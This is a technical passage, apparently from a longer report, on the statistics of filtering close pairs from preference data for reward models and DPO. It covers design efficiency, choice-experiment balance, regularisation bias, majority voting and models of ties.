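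The table also shows the result of spreading the labels equally over all six pairs. The last row gives each design's D-efficiency, the fraction of its labels that the best design would need to reach the same determinant.

| Gap being measured (V, or variance × number of labels) | Three neighbouring pairs | All six pairs | Only 1–3, 2–4 and 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 and 2 | 16 | 22 | 120 |
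| Items 2 and 3 | 16 | 19 | 154 |
| Items 3 and 4 | 16 | 22 | 120 |
| Items 1 and 3 | 32 | 27 | 33 |
| Items 2 and 4 | 32 | 27 | 33 |
| Items 1 and 4 | 48 | 36 | 87 |
| D-efficiency | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.35 |

The filtered design measures every gap less precisely than either alternative, including the wide gaps it compares directly. With the same total number of labels, the variance for items 1 and 3 is 33 from direct comparison and 32 from the chain through item 2. For items 1 and 4, the filtered design nearly doubles the variance. Labelling all six pairs equally measures the wide gaps best and the narrow ones slightly worse than the path does, and its average variance is 25.7, against 26.7 for the path. A developer who cared only about average variance would have some reason to include wide pairs, but no reason to drop the close ones.

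Redistributing the labels among the three remaining pairs can lower the average variance only to 83, with nearly half of the labels going to the pair 1–4. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz condition shows that the problem is the discarded pair, 2–3. Its λV is 0.1875 × 154, or about 29, compared with 3 for each pair that the filter keeps, so the first few labels moved to it would add almost ten times as much information as those they replace.

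With 300 labels, the path estimates the gap between items 2 and 3, which is truly 1.10, with a standard error of 0.23. The filtered design has a standard error of 0.72 and, by the usual normal approximation, puts the two items in the wrong order about 6% of the time. Even these figures are optimistic, because the estimate depends heavily on how many of the 100 labels on the pair 1–4 favour the worse item, and on average only three or four will. There is about a 3% chance that none will, in which case the filtered data give no finite estimate of the gap between items 2 and 3.

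These figures assume that the developer filters before labelling and spends the whole budget on the remaining pairs. A developer who labels all six pairs equally and then discards the close ones, as the Llama 3 team did with its lower grades, throws away half the labels in this example, which doubles every variance in the filtered column for the same budget.

Raising the threshold above 2.20 leaves only the pair 1–4. Items 2 and 3 are then unconnected, the determinant is zero, and no number of labels can show where they rank. Datasets with only two answers per prompt always have this weakness, because discarding a prompt's only comparison leaves no direct evidence about either answer. The learner can then learn about them only from other prompts, through the reward model's shared weights.

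### Larger sets of items

The loss is much smaller when each item meets many others. Han, Tang and Xu prove that if the number of items grows and the comparisons are dense enough, the variance of one item's estimated value approaches

1 / (the sum of λ over that item's own comparisons).

The uncertainty in the opponents' values no longer matters, because each opponent has many comparisons of its own. An item's standard error now depends only on the information from its direct comparisons. With 50 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.28 if all of them are even matches and 0.67 if every opponent is 3 log-odds away.

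For an item in the middle of a large population whose values are spread evenly over 4 log-odds, a label gives 0.190 units of information on average if opponents are chosen at random. Excluding opponents within 1 log-odds of the item lowers the average to 0.150, which raises the variance for a given number of labels by 27%. Excluding those within 1.5 log-odds raises it by 51%. These losses matter, but they are much smaller than the sevenfold and ninefold increases for neighbours in the four-item example. Sports leagues and public leaderboards that compare a fixed set of language models can resemble the large population, while sets of a few answers to one prompt are more like the four items.

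However, the theorem requires denser comparisons as the range of values grows, and for the Bradley–Terry model the required density grows exponentially with that range.

### Uniform designs as values spread out

A developer who knows nothing about the items' values would naturally divide the budget equally among all pairs. Kahle and colleagues measured how much worse this uniform design is than the best design for four items with values of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.25 times a scale factor. When the factor is zero, the items are equal and the uniform design is optimal. As the factor grows, the best design uses fewer of the six pairs: five from about 1.4, four from about 2.1, and only the three neighbouring pairs from 2.9. It drops the pair with the largest difference in value first, then the next largest, whereas a margin filter starts by removing the pairs with the smallest differences.

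In the limit where the gaps between neighbouring items are all very wide, the uniform design with four items needs twice as many labels as the best design, because only half of its labels go to neighbouring pairs. The same reasoning gives a factor of m/2 for m items, or five for ten answers to a prompt.

As the gaps between items widen, efficiency falls much faster for a filter that removes neighbouring pairs than for the uniform design. If each of the four items in the earlier example beat the next with odds of 9 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, the uniform design's efficiency would fall from 0.83 to 0.59. The filter's would fall from 0.35 to 0.06, and it would need about 15 times as many labels as the best design.

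## When values depend on features of the answers

A reward model scores an answer from features that many answers share, such as accuracy, length and tone. Whether a pair is worth labelling then depends on how much the two answers' features differ as well as how close their scores are.

### Information about a weight

Suppose an answer's value is a weighted sum of its features, and the developer wants to learn the weights. Write w for the list of weights and z for the list of differences between the two answers, with one entry per feature. The gap is d = w·z, which means each difference times its weight, added up. The information that one label gives about the weights is

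p(1 − p) · z zᵀ,

a matrix whose entry for features i and j is p(1 − p)zᵢzⱼ. The first factor is λ, which is still largest for an even match. The second factor grows with the square of the differences between the answers.

Giving every item its own value is a special case in which each item has a feature that no other item has. Every z then contains one 1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere. Since z is the same size for every pair, how informative a pair is depends only on λ, and close pairs are the most informative. When items share features, the size of z varies from pair to pair. If one close pair differs by a tenth as much on every feature as another close pair, labeling the first gives about a hundredth as much information.

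Two of the tied pairs from UltraFeedback are therefore at opposite extremes. The near-duplicate "infuse" pair has a z close to zero, so its label is nearly worthless. The trade-off pair about "How have you been?" has a large z and the largest possible λ.

The last layer of a reward model has exactly this form, because it multiplies the network's internal features by weights and adds the results. If training also changes the earlier layers, the formula holds approximately for small changes to the parameters, with each feature replaced by the slope of the score with respect to a parameter.

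### One feature

With a single feature, the information about its weight is λz². Since z = d/w, this equals λd²/w², so the best pair maximises λd². The maximum occurs when d(2p − 1) = 2, which gives a gap d of about 2.4. At that gap, the better answer wins about 92% of the time.

| Gap | Chance that the better answer wins | Information about the gap (share of maximum) | Information about the weight (share of maximum) | Labels for a standard error of 25% of the weight |
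|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 94% | 13% | 272 |
| 1 | 73% | 79% | 45% | 81 |
| 2 | 88% | 42% | 96% | 38 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 31% | 100% | 36 |
| 3 | 95% | 18% | 93% | 39 |
| 4 | 98% | 7% | 64% | 57 |
| 5 | 99% | 3% | 38% | 96 |

Choosing answers that differ more helps at first because an error in the weight then changes the predicted gap more. Beyond a gap of 2.4, the better answer wins so often that the labels hardly vary. Any gap from about 1.1 to 4.5 gives at least half the maximum.

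A margin filter does well here, because discarding pairs with gaps below 1 before labelling removes only pairs that carry less than half the maximum information. But with one feature, the developer has only one number to learn, so filtering can't lose any fine distinctions.

### A coarse feature and a fine one

Suppose an answer's value depends on two features, each either present or absent. The coarse feature, say factual correctness, has a weight of 3, and the fine one, say a clear layout, has a weight of 0.5. There are four kinds of pair that differ in at least one feature.

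| What differs | Gap | Chance that the better answer wins | λ | Kept by a filter at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout only | 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | No |
| Correctness only | 3 | 95% | 0.045 | Yes |
| Both, with one answer better on each | 3.5 | 97% | 0.028 | Yes |
| Both, with each answer better on one | 2.5 | 92% | 0.070 | Yes |

A filter at a gap of 2 keeps only pairs that differ on correctness. The learner can still estimate the weight of layout, but only by comparing how often the incorrect answer wins when it has the better layout (7.6% of the time) and when it has the worse one (2.9%).

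If the labels are split equally between these two kinds of pair, each label gives on average 0.049 units of information about the weight of layout. A pair that differs only on layout gives 0.235, or about 4.8 times as much. This comparison assumes that the developer already knows the weight of correctness. If the developer must estimate that weight from the same labels, the ratio rises to 5.8, and reaching a standard error of 0.25 on the weight of layout takes 395 labels with the equal split, compared with 68 using pairs that differ only on layout. The best possible split lowers the ratio only to 5.5. Giving a third of the labels to pairs that differ only on correctness raises the ratio to about 8.

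The D-optimal design for learning both weights together gives half the labels to pairs that differ only on layout and half to pairs in which each answer is better on one feature. With 300 labels, its standard errors are 0.35 for the weight of correctness and 0.17 for the weight of layout. The filtered design has a standard error of 0.29 for both. It therefore estimates the weight of correctness somewhat more precisely, which may be why its lower precision on layout is easy to miss. But it has about a 4% chance of giving a clear layout a negative weight, which would wrongly suggest that people dislike it, compared with less than 0.2% for the D-optimal design.

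The filtered design has a D-efficiency of 0.70, compared with 0.35 in the four-item example. The loss is smaller because a wide pair can still give information about a fine feature if its answers differ on that feature. Pairing the best answer with the worst removes this advantage. If answers with all four combinations of features are available, the best has both features and the worst has neither, so every pair has a gap of 3.5. However many labels are collected, they then determine only the sum of the two weights, not how much of it comes from correctness and how much from layout.

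### Utility balance in choice experiments

Researchers in marketing and environmental economics have argued over the same question since the 1990s. In a choice experiment, people pick between options described by attributes, such as two holidays with different prices and beaches. The researcher then estimates a weight for each attribute. Researchers in these fields call an option's value its "utility", and a choice has utility balance when its options are about equally attractive.

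The traditional approach builds a design as if all the weights were zero. Under that assumption, every choice is an even match, λ is the same for all of them, and the researcher should make the options as different as possible. Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, objected that researchers usually have reasonable guesses about the weights, and that using them produces more efficient designs, whose options are closer in utility. In one of their examples, the improved design balanced 11 of 15 pairs, up from none in the original, and was 33% more efficient.

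Their paper also lists minimum overlap, which means that the options in a choice should share as few attribute levels as possible. Overlap makes entries of z zero, and imbalance makes λ small. A design that avoids both consists of trade-off pairs.

*Valuing Environmental Amenities Using Stated Choice Studies*, a 2006 handbook edited by Kanninen, shows this with soup recipes that vary in meat, noodles and vegetables. Suppose everyone prefers beef to chicken and likes both noodles and vegetables. If the two recipes in each pair differ by one ingredient, one is always better, and the choices provide no information, according to the handbook. Pairing each recipe with its opposite gives four pairs, three of which make people weigh one ingredient against others. The fourth pairs the best recipe with the worst, so the researcher can drop it without losing information, even though the remaining design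 is no longer orthogonal. Orthogonality, which means that the attributes are uncorrelated, was highly valued in older design theory.

The handbook's conclusion that pairs with a plainly better option are wasteful holds only if people nearly always choose that option. In the layout example, the answers differ only in layout, and the better one wins just 62% of the time, so the label is highly informative about layout. A pair is wasteful when one answer wins nearly 100% of the time, and an improvement on a single fine-grained feature may never produce a win rate that high.

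#### How much balance is best

Perfect balance is also a mistake, because it makes the information matrix singular when people rate how strongly they prefer one option to another, as Hauser and Toubia (2005) show in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*. In their simulations, a popular method designed to produce balanced rating questions was 26.5% less efficient than a fixed orthogonal design.

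The same algebra applies to choices. If w·z = 0 for every pair, each label is equally likely to go either way, and weights that are all zero fit the data as well as the true ones. We can estimate the ratios between the weights from these labels, but not their overall size. A good design therefore needs some pairs whose answers differ in value.

*Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments* (Kanninen, 2002) derives D-optimal designs that use one attribute to steer the choice probabilities and treat the rest much as a standard design does. Price is a natural candidate for that attribute, since a researcher can set it to almost any number. A short calculation gives the best choice probability for pairs in such a design. Suppose there are K features, and all but one differ by a fixed amount in either direction. If the researcher keeps the differences uncorrelated and uses the last feature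 to give every pair the same gap d in value, the determinant of the information matrix is proportional to λᴷd², where p is the probability of choosing the higher-valued answer and λ = p(1 − p). The determinant is largest when d(2p − 1) = 2/K.

| Features | Best gap | Chance that the better option wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 92% |
| 2 | 1.54 | 82% |
| 3 | 1.22 | 77% |
| 4 | 1.04 | 74% |
| 8 | 0.72 | 67% |
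| 100 | 0.20 | 55% |

The best pairs have smaller gaps as features are added. A gap is needed to estimate the overall scale, but the scale is only one direction in the space of features, and all the other directions benefit from a large λ. With eight features, putting every pair at a gap of 2.4, the best choice for a single feature, gives an efficiency of 47%, while a gap of 0.1 gives 69%.

Reward models have thousands of internal features, so this calculation favours pairs of answers that are close in value and far apart in content. It is only a rough guide, because a developer can't set the features of a generated answer at will and may not care equally about every weight. Still, Pang and colleagues found a negative correlation between rating difference and embedding distance. If embedding distances reflect features that matter, this finding counts against margin filters, because the pairs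 they remove would tend to have both the larger λ and the larger z.

Scarpa and Rose (2008), in *Design efficiency for non-market valuation with choice modelling*, describe two schools of design. One school's designs maximise the differences between options, and the other's minimise the variance of the estimated weights using prior beliefs about them. Scarpa and Rose belong to the second and argue that researchers can nearly always predict at least that people dislike higher prices. They also compute a balance score that runs from 0, when every choice has a completely dominant option, to 100%, when all options are equally likely to be chosen. For pairs, this score is the average of 4p(1 − p), which is λ as a share of its maximum. The score does not include z, so a design of near-duplicate options would score almost 100%. Scarpa and Rose use it to detect dominated options and use other measures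 for efficiency.

Balance is a by-product of efficiency. Ferrini and Scarpa (2005), in *Experimental Designs for Environmental Valuation with Choice-Experiments*, point out that later designs, which allow for uncertainty about the weights, violate utility balance and are more efficient than Huber and Zwerina's. They also compared four designs in simulations based on a real survey about rural landscapes. The designs that used good prior information looked promising, but when the researcher had assumed the wrong model, a conventional design produced less biased estimates. A developer who uses a poor reward model to pick trade-off pairs faces a similar risk, because pairs with similar scores under that model may not be balanced.

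#### Whether balanced choices are harder to answer

The efficiency calculations assume that people answer every question with the same consistency. *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments* (Louviere, Islam and colleagues, 2008) tested this with 44 experiments on two product categories, varying the number of attributes and how far the options differed on them. People answered less consistently as the designs became more statistically efficient.

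A little inconsistency can cancel the benefit. If harder questions multiply every gap by a factor s below 1, the information a close pair gives about the original weights is multiplied by roughly s². A 33% gain in efficiency therefore disappears if s drops to 0.87, which at a gap of 1 would lower the better option's win rate only from 73% to 70%.

Ribeiro, Carson and colleagues (2016), in *Possible design-induced artifacts associated with designs for discrete choice experiments*, looked for effects of the design itself in four datasets. They found that how often a single set of weights could reproduce all of a person's choices appeared to depend on the design. This is weaker evidence of confusion, because some designs are easier to fit perfectly even if people answer in the same way. They also reviewed earlier work and found that adding attributes almost always affects people's choices, and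 that some people seemed to ignore all but a few attributes. Two long answers from a language model can differ in far more ways than two holidays, so this problem may well be worse for judges comparing such answers.

Hauser and Toubia cite earlier suggestions that balanced choices also improve the data, because people find difficult choices more interesting, spend longer on them, and therefore make fewer errors. Their own data did not support this for ratings. In a study of laptop bags, 80 people answered balanced questions and 88 answered a fixed orthogonal set, and the estimated response error was 16% larger for the balanced questions. For choices, however, they recommend utility balance to researchers who want challenging questions, and they prove that the best pairs become more balanced as people answer more accurately. More accurate answers widen every gap in log-odds, so a smaller difference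 between the options is enough.

### Connectivity with shared features

When every item has its own value, comparisons must link the items in a graph. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend this idea to reward models of any form. Take two reward functions, f and g, that the model could represent, and write Δf for the difference in score that f gives the two answers in a pair. Connectivity is the smallest possible value, over all choices of f and g, of

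(average of (Δf − Δg)² over the training pairs) / (variance of f − g over answers to the same test prompt).

If this ratio is close to zero, two reward functions can agree on nearly every training pair and still disagree about the answers that matter at test time, so the training data can't determine which is right. The researchers prove that the average squared error in the predicted gaps is at most a constant times a measure of the model's complexity, divided by connectivity.

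When each item has its own separate value, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian measures connectivity. It is zero when the graph splits into unconnected parts. When values are a weighted sum of features, the corresponding measure is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of feature differences. Pairs of near-duplicate answers add almost nothing to this eigenvalue. It is zero if some feature never differs within a pair, or if two features always differ together, as in the best-against-worst pairs above.

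But connectivity leaves out λ. The proof replaces p(1 − p) with its lowest value over all gaps the model allows, and moves that value into the constant. Suppose the test answers in the correctness-and-layout example have each feature half the time, independently. Every filtered pair differs on both features, so the filtered design has a connectivity of 4, compared with 0.76 for the D-optimal design. Yet the filtered design's average squared error in predicted gaps is about 8% higher than the D-optimal design's. Connectivity can reveal a direction the data don't cover, but it is a poor guide to whether the pairs are too wide.

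#### Easy and hard negatives

Pukdee and colleagues tested connectivity on artificial data with 16 items, whose fixed true scores, between −1 and 1, came from a small neural network. They varied how they drew the rejected item in each pair, from very low-scoring items ("easy negatives") to very high-scoring ones ("hard negatives"). Both extremes lowered connectivity. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

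Accuracy probably suffered with very easy or hard negatives because a few items took up most of the comparisons, leaving the rest poorly connected. Given how the pairs were sampled, the result doesn't support a warning against both wide and close pairs. To keep the true scores consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, the researchers drew the preferred item from the distribution of rejected items, reweighted by the exponential of the score. With scores between −1 and 1, this reweighting changes the relative frequency of two items by a factor of at most 7.4, whereas the setting for very easy or hard negatives can change it by a factor of up to e³², or about 80 trillion. In the extreme settings, the preferred and rejected items therefore both came mostly from the bottom of the range or both from the top, so the "easy" pairs mainly compared bad items with other bad items.

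In another test, the researchers multiplied all the true scores by a constant and chose the distribution of rejected items to maximise connectivity. This choice raised connectivity at every scale but improved accuracy only when the scores were far apart. When the scores were close together, the main problem was too little data to tell them apart, and raising connectivity didn't solve it.

#### What the argument for large margins is about

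The same paper advises developers to collect data with both large margins and good connectivity, but its argument for large margins doesn't support a margin filter. The argument is that an error in the estimated gap between two answers can't reverse their order if the error is smaller than the true gap. A reward model will therefore rank more test pairs correctly if the answers in them are further apart in true value, and this holds whichever pairs the developer used for training.

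The experiment on margins also changed the target rather than the choice of pairs. The researchers replaced the 16 true scores for each context with evenly spaced ones in the same order, making the smallest gap 0.125, and generated new labels from them. A model trained on these labels ranked items more accurately, especially with little data, and the benefit was greatest for the pairs that had originally been closest. A developer who discards close pairs doesn't get this benefit, because the reward model still has to rank answers that are just as close, with less evidence about the difference. Unlike discarding pairs, clearer instructions or more consistent judges could widen the gaps themselves.

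#### Four preference datasets

Pukdee and colleagues also trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. They fitted only a final layer of weights, using fixed features from a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. They tested all four models on UltraFeedback pairs that another reward model had relabelled.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity to the test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
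|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP, a collection of preferences from Reddit, has the smallest margin but still beats the two safety-focused datasets. The researchers attribute this to SHP's better coverage of the general requests in UltraFeedback. They attribute UltraFeedback's lead over SHP to UltraFeedback's larger margin.

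The first explanation is plausible, although PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and slightly higher accuracy. The second is harder to accept. UltraFeedback was the only dataset tested on its own kind of data, which could explain its lead even if margins had no effect. The margins are also outputs of the trained models. Even the smallest, 8.8, would imply odds of nearly 7,000 to 1 if it were a true gap, and people are rarely that consistent. The four datasets also differ in subject, writers and judges, and none of the comparisons involved removing close pairs from a dataset, so the results don't show what a margin filter would do.

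## Does discarding close pairs bias the learned values?

Collecting more labels brings an imprecise estimate closer to the true value, but a biased estimate settles on a different value. The argument that a margin filter causes bias has three steps. First, wide pairs carry little information about fine distinctions. Second, a learner that sees only wide pairs will therefore get fine distinctions systematically wrong. Third, the errors will all run in one direction, making fine distinctions too small relative to coarse ones.

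The four-item and correctness-and-layout examples support the first step, at least when the budget is limited. The other two steps depend on whether the Bradley–Terry model is right, how many labels the developer has, and whether filtering happens before or after labelling.

### A correct model and plenty of labels

Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds and the developer discards close pairs before anyone labels them. Maximum likelihood then chooses the weights ŵ that satisfy

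Σ (y − σ(ŵ·z)) z = 0,

where the sum runs over the labelled pairs, y is 1 if the first answer won and 0 if it lost, and z lists the differences in features. At the true weights, every term in this sum averages zero, because the average of y for a pair is exactly its true win rate. That holds for each pair separately, so leaving some pairs out does not move the solution. The filter changes only how far the estimates scatter around it.

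Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) state in *Iterative Data Smoothing* that when each item has its own value, the estimates converge to the true values as the number of labels grows. This holds for any fixed distribution of comparisons that connects the items. Pukdee and colleagues prove a similar result for reward models of any form. If the model can represent the true win rates, the best fit reproduces them for every pair the data cover.

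This guarantee doesn't cover pairs whose gap the data leave undetermined, such as those that differ only in layout when a developer always pairs the best answer with the worst. But if the remaining pairs are varied enough to determine every weight, the learner eventually gets fine distinctions right. The filtered four-item design needs many more labels than the path, but its estimates also converge to the true gaps.

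The filter must act before labelling, though. A developer can safely use margins from a reward model trained on other labels. If the reward model was trained on the same labels it now filters, it will give a higher score to an answer that won by luck, which makes the pair more likely to be kept.

Even in this favourable case, maximum likelihood slightly overestimates the gap when labels are limited. For one pair with n labels and a true win rate of p, the estimated gap is too wide by about (2p − 1)/(2np(1 − p)). With 100 labels, the excess is about 0.10 for a true gap of 3 and 0.005 for a true gap of 0.5. Halving the number of labels roughly doubles the error.

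### Few labels

If all n labels on a pair agree, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap between the two items' values, based on that pair alone, is infinite. The chance of this is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability that a label favors the first item, and it rises steeply with the true gap. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) uses this chance to bound how often a fit fails.

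| Gap | Chance that ten labels all agree |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 3 | 62% |
| 4 | 83% |

Other comparisons can still keep the fit finite. A finite fit exists exactly when, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) credit this condition to Zermelo and to Lester Ford in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*. In the four-item example, where each item beats the next with odds of 3 to 1, suppose each of three pairs gets ten labels. There is no finite fit 16% of the time if the pairs are neighbours, and 87% of the time if they are the three wide pairs that survive the filter.

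Bong and Rinaldo also prove a guarantee that doesn't require seeing the results. It applies when the number of comparisons, multiplied by the second-smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix per comparison, is at least twice the natural logarithm of the number of items. The condition then fails with a probability of at most 2 divided by the square root of the number of items, or 20% for 100 items. Wide gaps lower the eigenvalue, so a design made of wide pairs needs more comparisons for the guarantee to apply.

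Zhu and colleagues show that comparing a pair only once can badly distort the fitted values. In their example, three items have true values of 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third once. Whichever item wins that single comparison, the fitted gap between the first and third items is infinite. There is a 27% chance that the third item wins and is ranked first. A language model trained to maximize the fitted values without restraint would then always choose the wrong item.

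Language-model data are an extreme case because most pairs have a single label. Shared weights help by pooling evidence across pairs, but these models have many weights. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for its 70-billion-parameter successor. A final layer with 4,096 weights can reproduce any labels on 4,096 pairs if no pair's feature differences are a linear combination of the others'. Statisticians call this complete separation. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* distinguishes it from quasi-complete separation, in which only some of the fitted probabilities reach 1. In both cases, no finite set of values maximizes the likelihood.

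#### How regularisation favours coarse features

Developers avoid infinite weights by penalising large ones or stopping training early. The result then depends partly on the penalty, especially where the labels provide little information.

Take answers that are correct half the time and well laid out half the time, independently, with true weights of 3 and 0.5 as before. The developer labels 100 pairs that differ on at least one feature, and adds half the sum of the squared weights to the total loss. A filter at a gap of 2 removes the third of these pairs that differ only in layout, and the developer labels wide pairs in their place. If the labels come out in exactly their expected proportions, the fitted weights are:

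| Data | Weight of correctness | Weight of layout | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 3.00 | 0.50 | 6.0 |
| All pairs | 2.40 | 0.41 | 5.8 |
| Wide pairs only | 2.52 | 0.26 | 9.7 |

Without the filter, the penalty shrinks both weights by about a fifth and leaves their ratio almost unchanged. With the filter, the weight on correctness falls by 16% and the weight on layout by 48%. This is the predicted bias toward coarse distinctions, and it appears even though the model is correct and the developer chose the pairs before labelling.

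Early stopping has the same effect, but more strongly. If both weights start at zero, the first small training step moves them in a ratio of about 6 to 1 on the full set of pairs, which happens to be close to the true ratio. On the filtered set, the ratio is 39 to 1. The weight of layout catches up later in training, so the bias depends on when training stops.

The effect shrinks as labels accumulate. With 10,000 labels and the same penalty, the filtered fit gives layout a weight of about 0.495. Held-out pairs that have passed the same filter hardly test the weight of layout, so they give a developer little help in choosing the penalty or stopping point.

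Neural networks may also tend to learn strong features at the expense of weaker ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses networks trained with cross-entropy, the same kind of loss that reward models use. Once a strong feature classifies an example correctly and confidently, that example contributes almost nothing to further training, so weaker features stop improving. The paper proves that, in a simplified network with two features and a penalty on the weights, making the stronger feature stronger lowers the network's response to the weaker one. It also reports an experiment in which a network with 500 hidden units was trained to separate two groups of points. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only the horizontal axis, even with longer training, dropout or a different optimiser.

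Close pairs interrupt this process. If two answers are equally correct, correctness can't explain the label, and the only way to lower the loss is to learn about layout. A margin filter removes these pairs. The paper proposes penalising the network's outputs instead of its weights, which for a reward model would mean penalising large score differences. It also acknowledges that ignoring weak features can prevent overfitting when the dominant feature is equally reliable at test time.

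#### DPO with one label per pair

DPO has less protection against extreme values than a reward model does. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers two answers, one of which judges always prefer. The Bradley–Terry gap is then infinite, and the best policy never gives the worse answer, however heavily the developer penalises departures from the starting model. Labels can be unanimous even when the true preference is less extreme. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three labels will all favour it about half the time, and a single label always looks unanimous.

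The researchers argue that reward models avoid this in practice because developers regularise them, which keeps their scores below the infinite values that would best fit the labels. DPO has no separate reward model and so loses this regularisation, although early stopping can replace some of it. The researchers' alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), optimises the win rate itself instead of its log-odds. On the log-odds scale, raising a win rate from 99.0% to 99.3% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. On the win-rate scale, the increase from 50% to 60% counts about 30 times as much as the other, so IPO puts relatively more weight on close calls.

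When training reward models, Zhu and colleagues instead move the recorded labels toward the model's own predictions during each pass over the data. Pairs with many labels still have time to shape the learned values, while pairs with very few have little influence. This prevents the runaway estimate in their three-item example, but it also largely ignores any close pair that a filter has made rare.

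### Selection on labels

Suppose five people vote on each pair, and the better answer has a true win rate of 60%, or log-odds of 0.41. Fitting to every vote recovers this value. If the developer records only the majority verdict, the better answer wins 68% of the time, because a majority is right more often than a single voter, and the fitted log-odds rise to 0.77.

Now suppose the developer also discards pairs on which fewer than four people agree. The better answer gets at least four votes 33.7% of the time, and the worse one 8.7% of the time. The better answer therefore wins 79% of the remaining verdicts, which gives log-odds of 1.35. Collecting more labels in the same way would not correct this error, but it would make the developer more confident in the estimate.

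| Labels used | Share of pairs kept (true win rate 60%) | Fitted log-odds (true value 0.41) | Share of pairs kept (true win rate 95%) | Fitted log-odds (true value 2.94) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote | 100% | 0.41 | 100% | 2.94 |
| Majority verdict | 100% | 0.77 | 100% | 6.76 |
| At least four in agreement | 42% | 1.35 | 98% | 10.39 |
| Unanimous | 9% | 2.03 | 77% | 14.72 |

With five voters, requiring unanimity multiplies every gap by exactly five, because the odds of five votes one way rather than five the other are the odds of a single vote raised to the fifth power. Majority verdicts stretch wide gaps somewhat more than narrow ones, by a factor of 2.3 at a win rate of 95% and 1.9 at 60%.

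A uniform stretch preserves the ranking and the ratios between gaps, so it isn't a bias toward coarse distinctions, but it does make the learner overconfident. It also affects the language model's training, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, the penalty for moving away from the starting point. A developer who tunes β by looking at the final model may correct for the stretch without knowing it, while one who copies β from a project with different labelling rules won't.

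*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) works out the general case for weighted features. With m voters per example and normally distributed features, a model fitted to majority verdicts learns the right ratios between the weights but makes all of them too large by a factor of roughly √m. A model fitted to every vote also gets the scale right, and the variance of its estimated ratios falls in proportion to 1/m, compared with 1/√m for majority verdicts. The variance falls more slowly with majority verdicts because they are nearly certain unless the pair is very close, so only about one pair in √m provides much information.

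Majority voting and margin filters therefore work badly together. Cheng and colleagues show that majority verdicts lose little when most examples are near an even split and much more when few are. They add that aggregation tends to make such data separable, in which case there may be no finite fit. A developer who discards the close pairs and then takes majority verdicts on the rest removes most of the disagreement that could have kept the learned values finite.

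But Cheng and colleagues also find that majority verdicts have an advantage when the model is wrong. If voters follow different response curves, or if none of them follows the logistic curve, adding voters eventually stops improving the ratios in a model fitted to every vote but keeps improving them in a model fitted to majority verdicts. So a developer who cares about ranking and distrusts the Bradley–Terry curve has some reason to aggregate votes, although the resulting scale will mean little.

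Discarding pairs with close ratings can cause the same stretch, even without any votes. In the earlier example of noisy AI ratings, a threshold of one point raises the log-odds of a correct ordering from 0.82 to 1.55 for a pair with a true difference of half a point.

#### Dropping ties

Some developers let judges declare a tie and then discard the tied pairs. Whether this biases the learned values depends on why judges declare ties, and the answer differs between two standard models of ties.

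Write a and b for the exponentials of two answers' values. In Davidson's model, the chances of a win for the first answer, a win for the second and a tie are in the proportions

a : b : δ√(ab),

where a larger δ means more ties. Ties are most common when the answers are equally good. Removing them leaves odds of a to b, exactly as in the Bradley–Terry model, as Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, point out. Dropping ties therefore doesn't bias the values at all, even though it removes mostly close pairs and even though the developer selects them by their labels. It does lose information, because the estimates in the full model depend on each item's wins plus half its ties.

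The model of Rao and Kupper starts from perception. A judge senses the difference between two answers with some random error and declares a tie if the sensed difference is below a threshold. The chance that the first answer wins is then

a / (a + θb),

where θ is 1 if there are no ties and grows with the threshold. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, note that the ratio of the two answers' chances of winning no longer equals a/b, as it does in Davidson's model. After the ties are gone, a gap of d appears as

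d + log((1 + θeᵈ)/(θ + eᵈ)).

The extra term is positive when d is positive, so every fitted gap is wider than the true one. For small gaps, the fitted value is 2θ/(θ + 1) times the true one. For large gaps, the extra term levels off at log θ, so it becomes a smaller fraction of the gap as the gap grows.

Developers who force judges to choose get the opposite error. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) assume that judges who see a tie pick an answer at random, and prove that this shrinks the Rao–Kupper gaps. The table uses a tie rate of one half for equally good answers, which gives θ = 3 and δ = 2.

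| True gap | Davidson, ties dropped | Rao–Kupper, ties dropped | Rao–Kupper, ties broken at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.98 | 2.54 |

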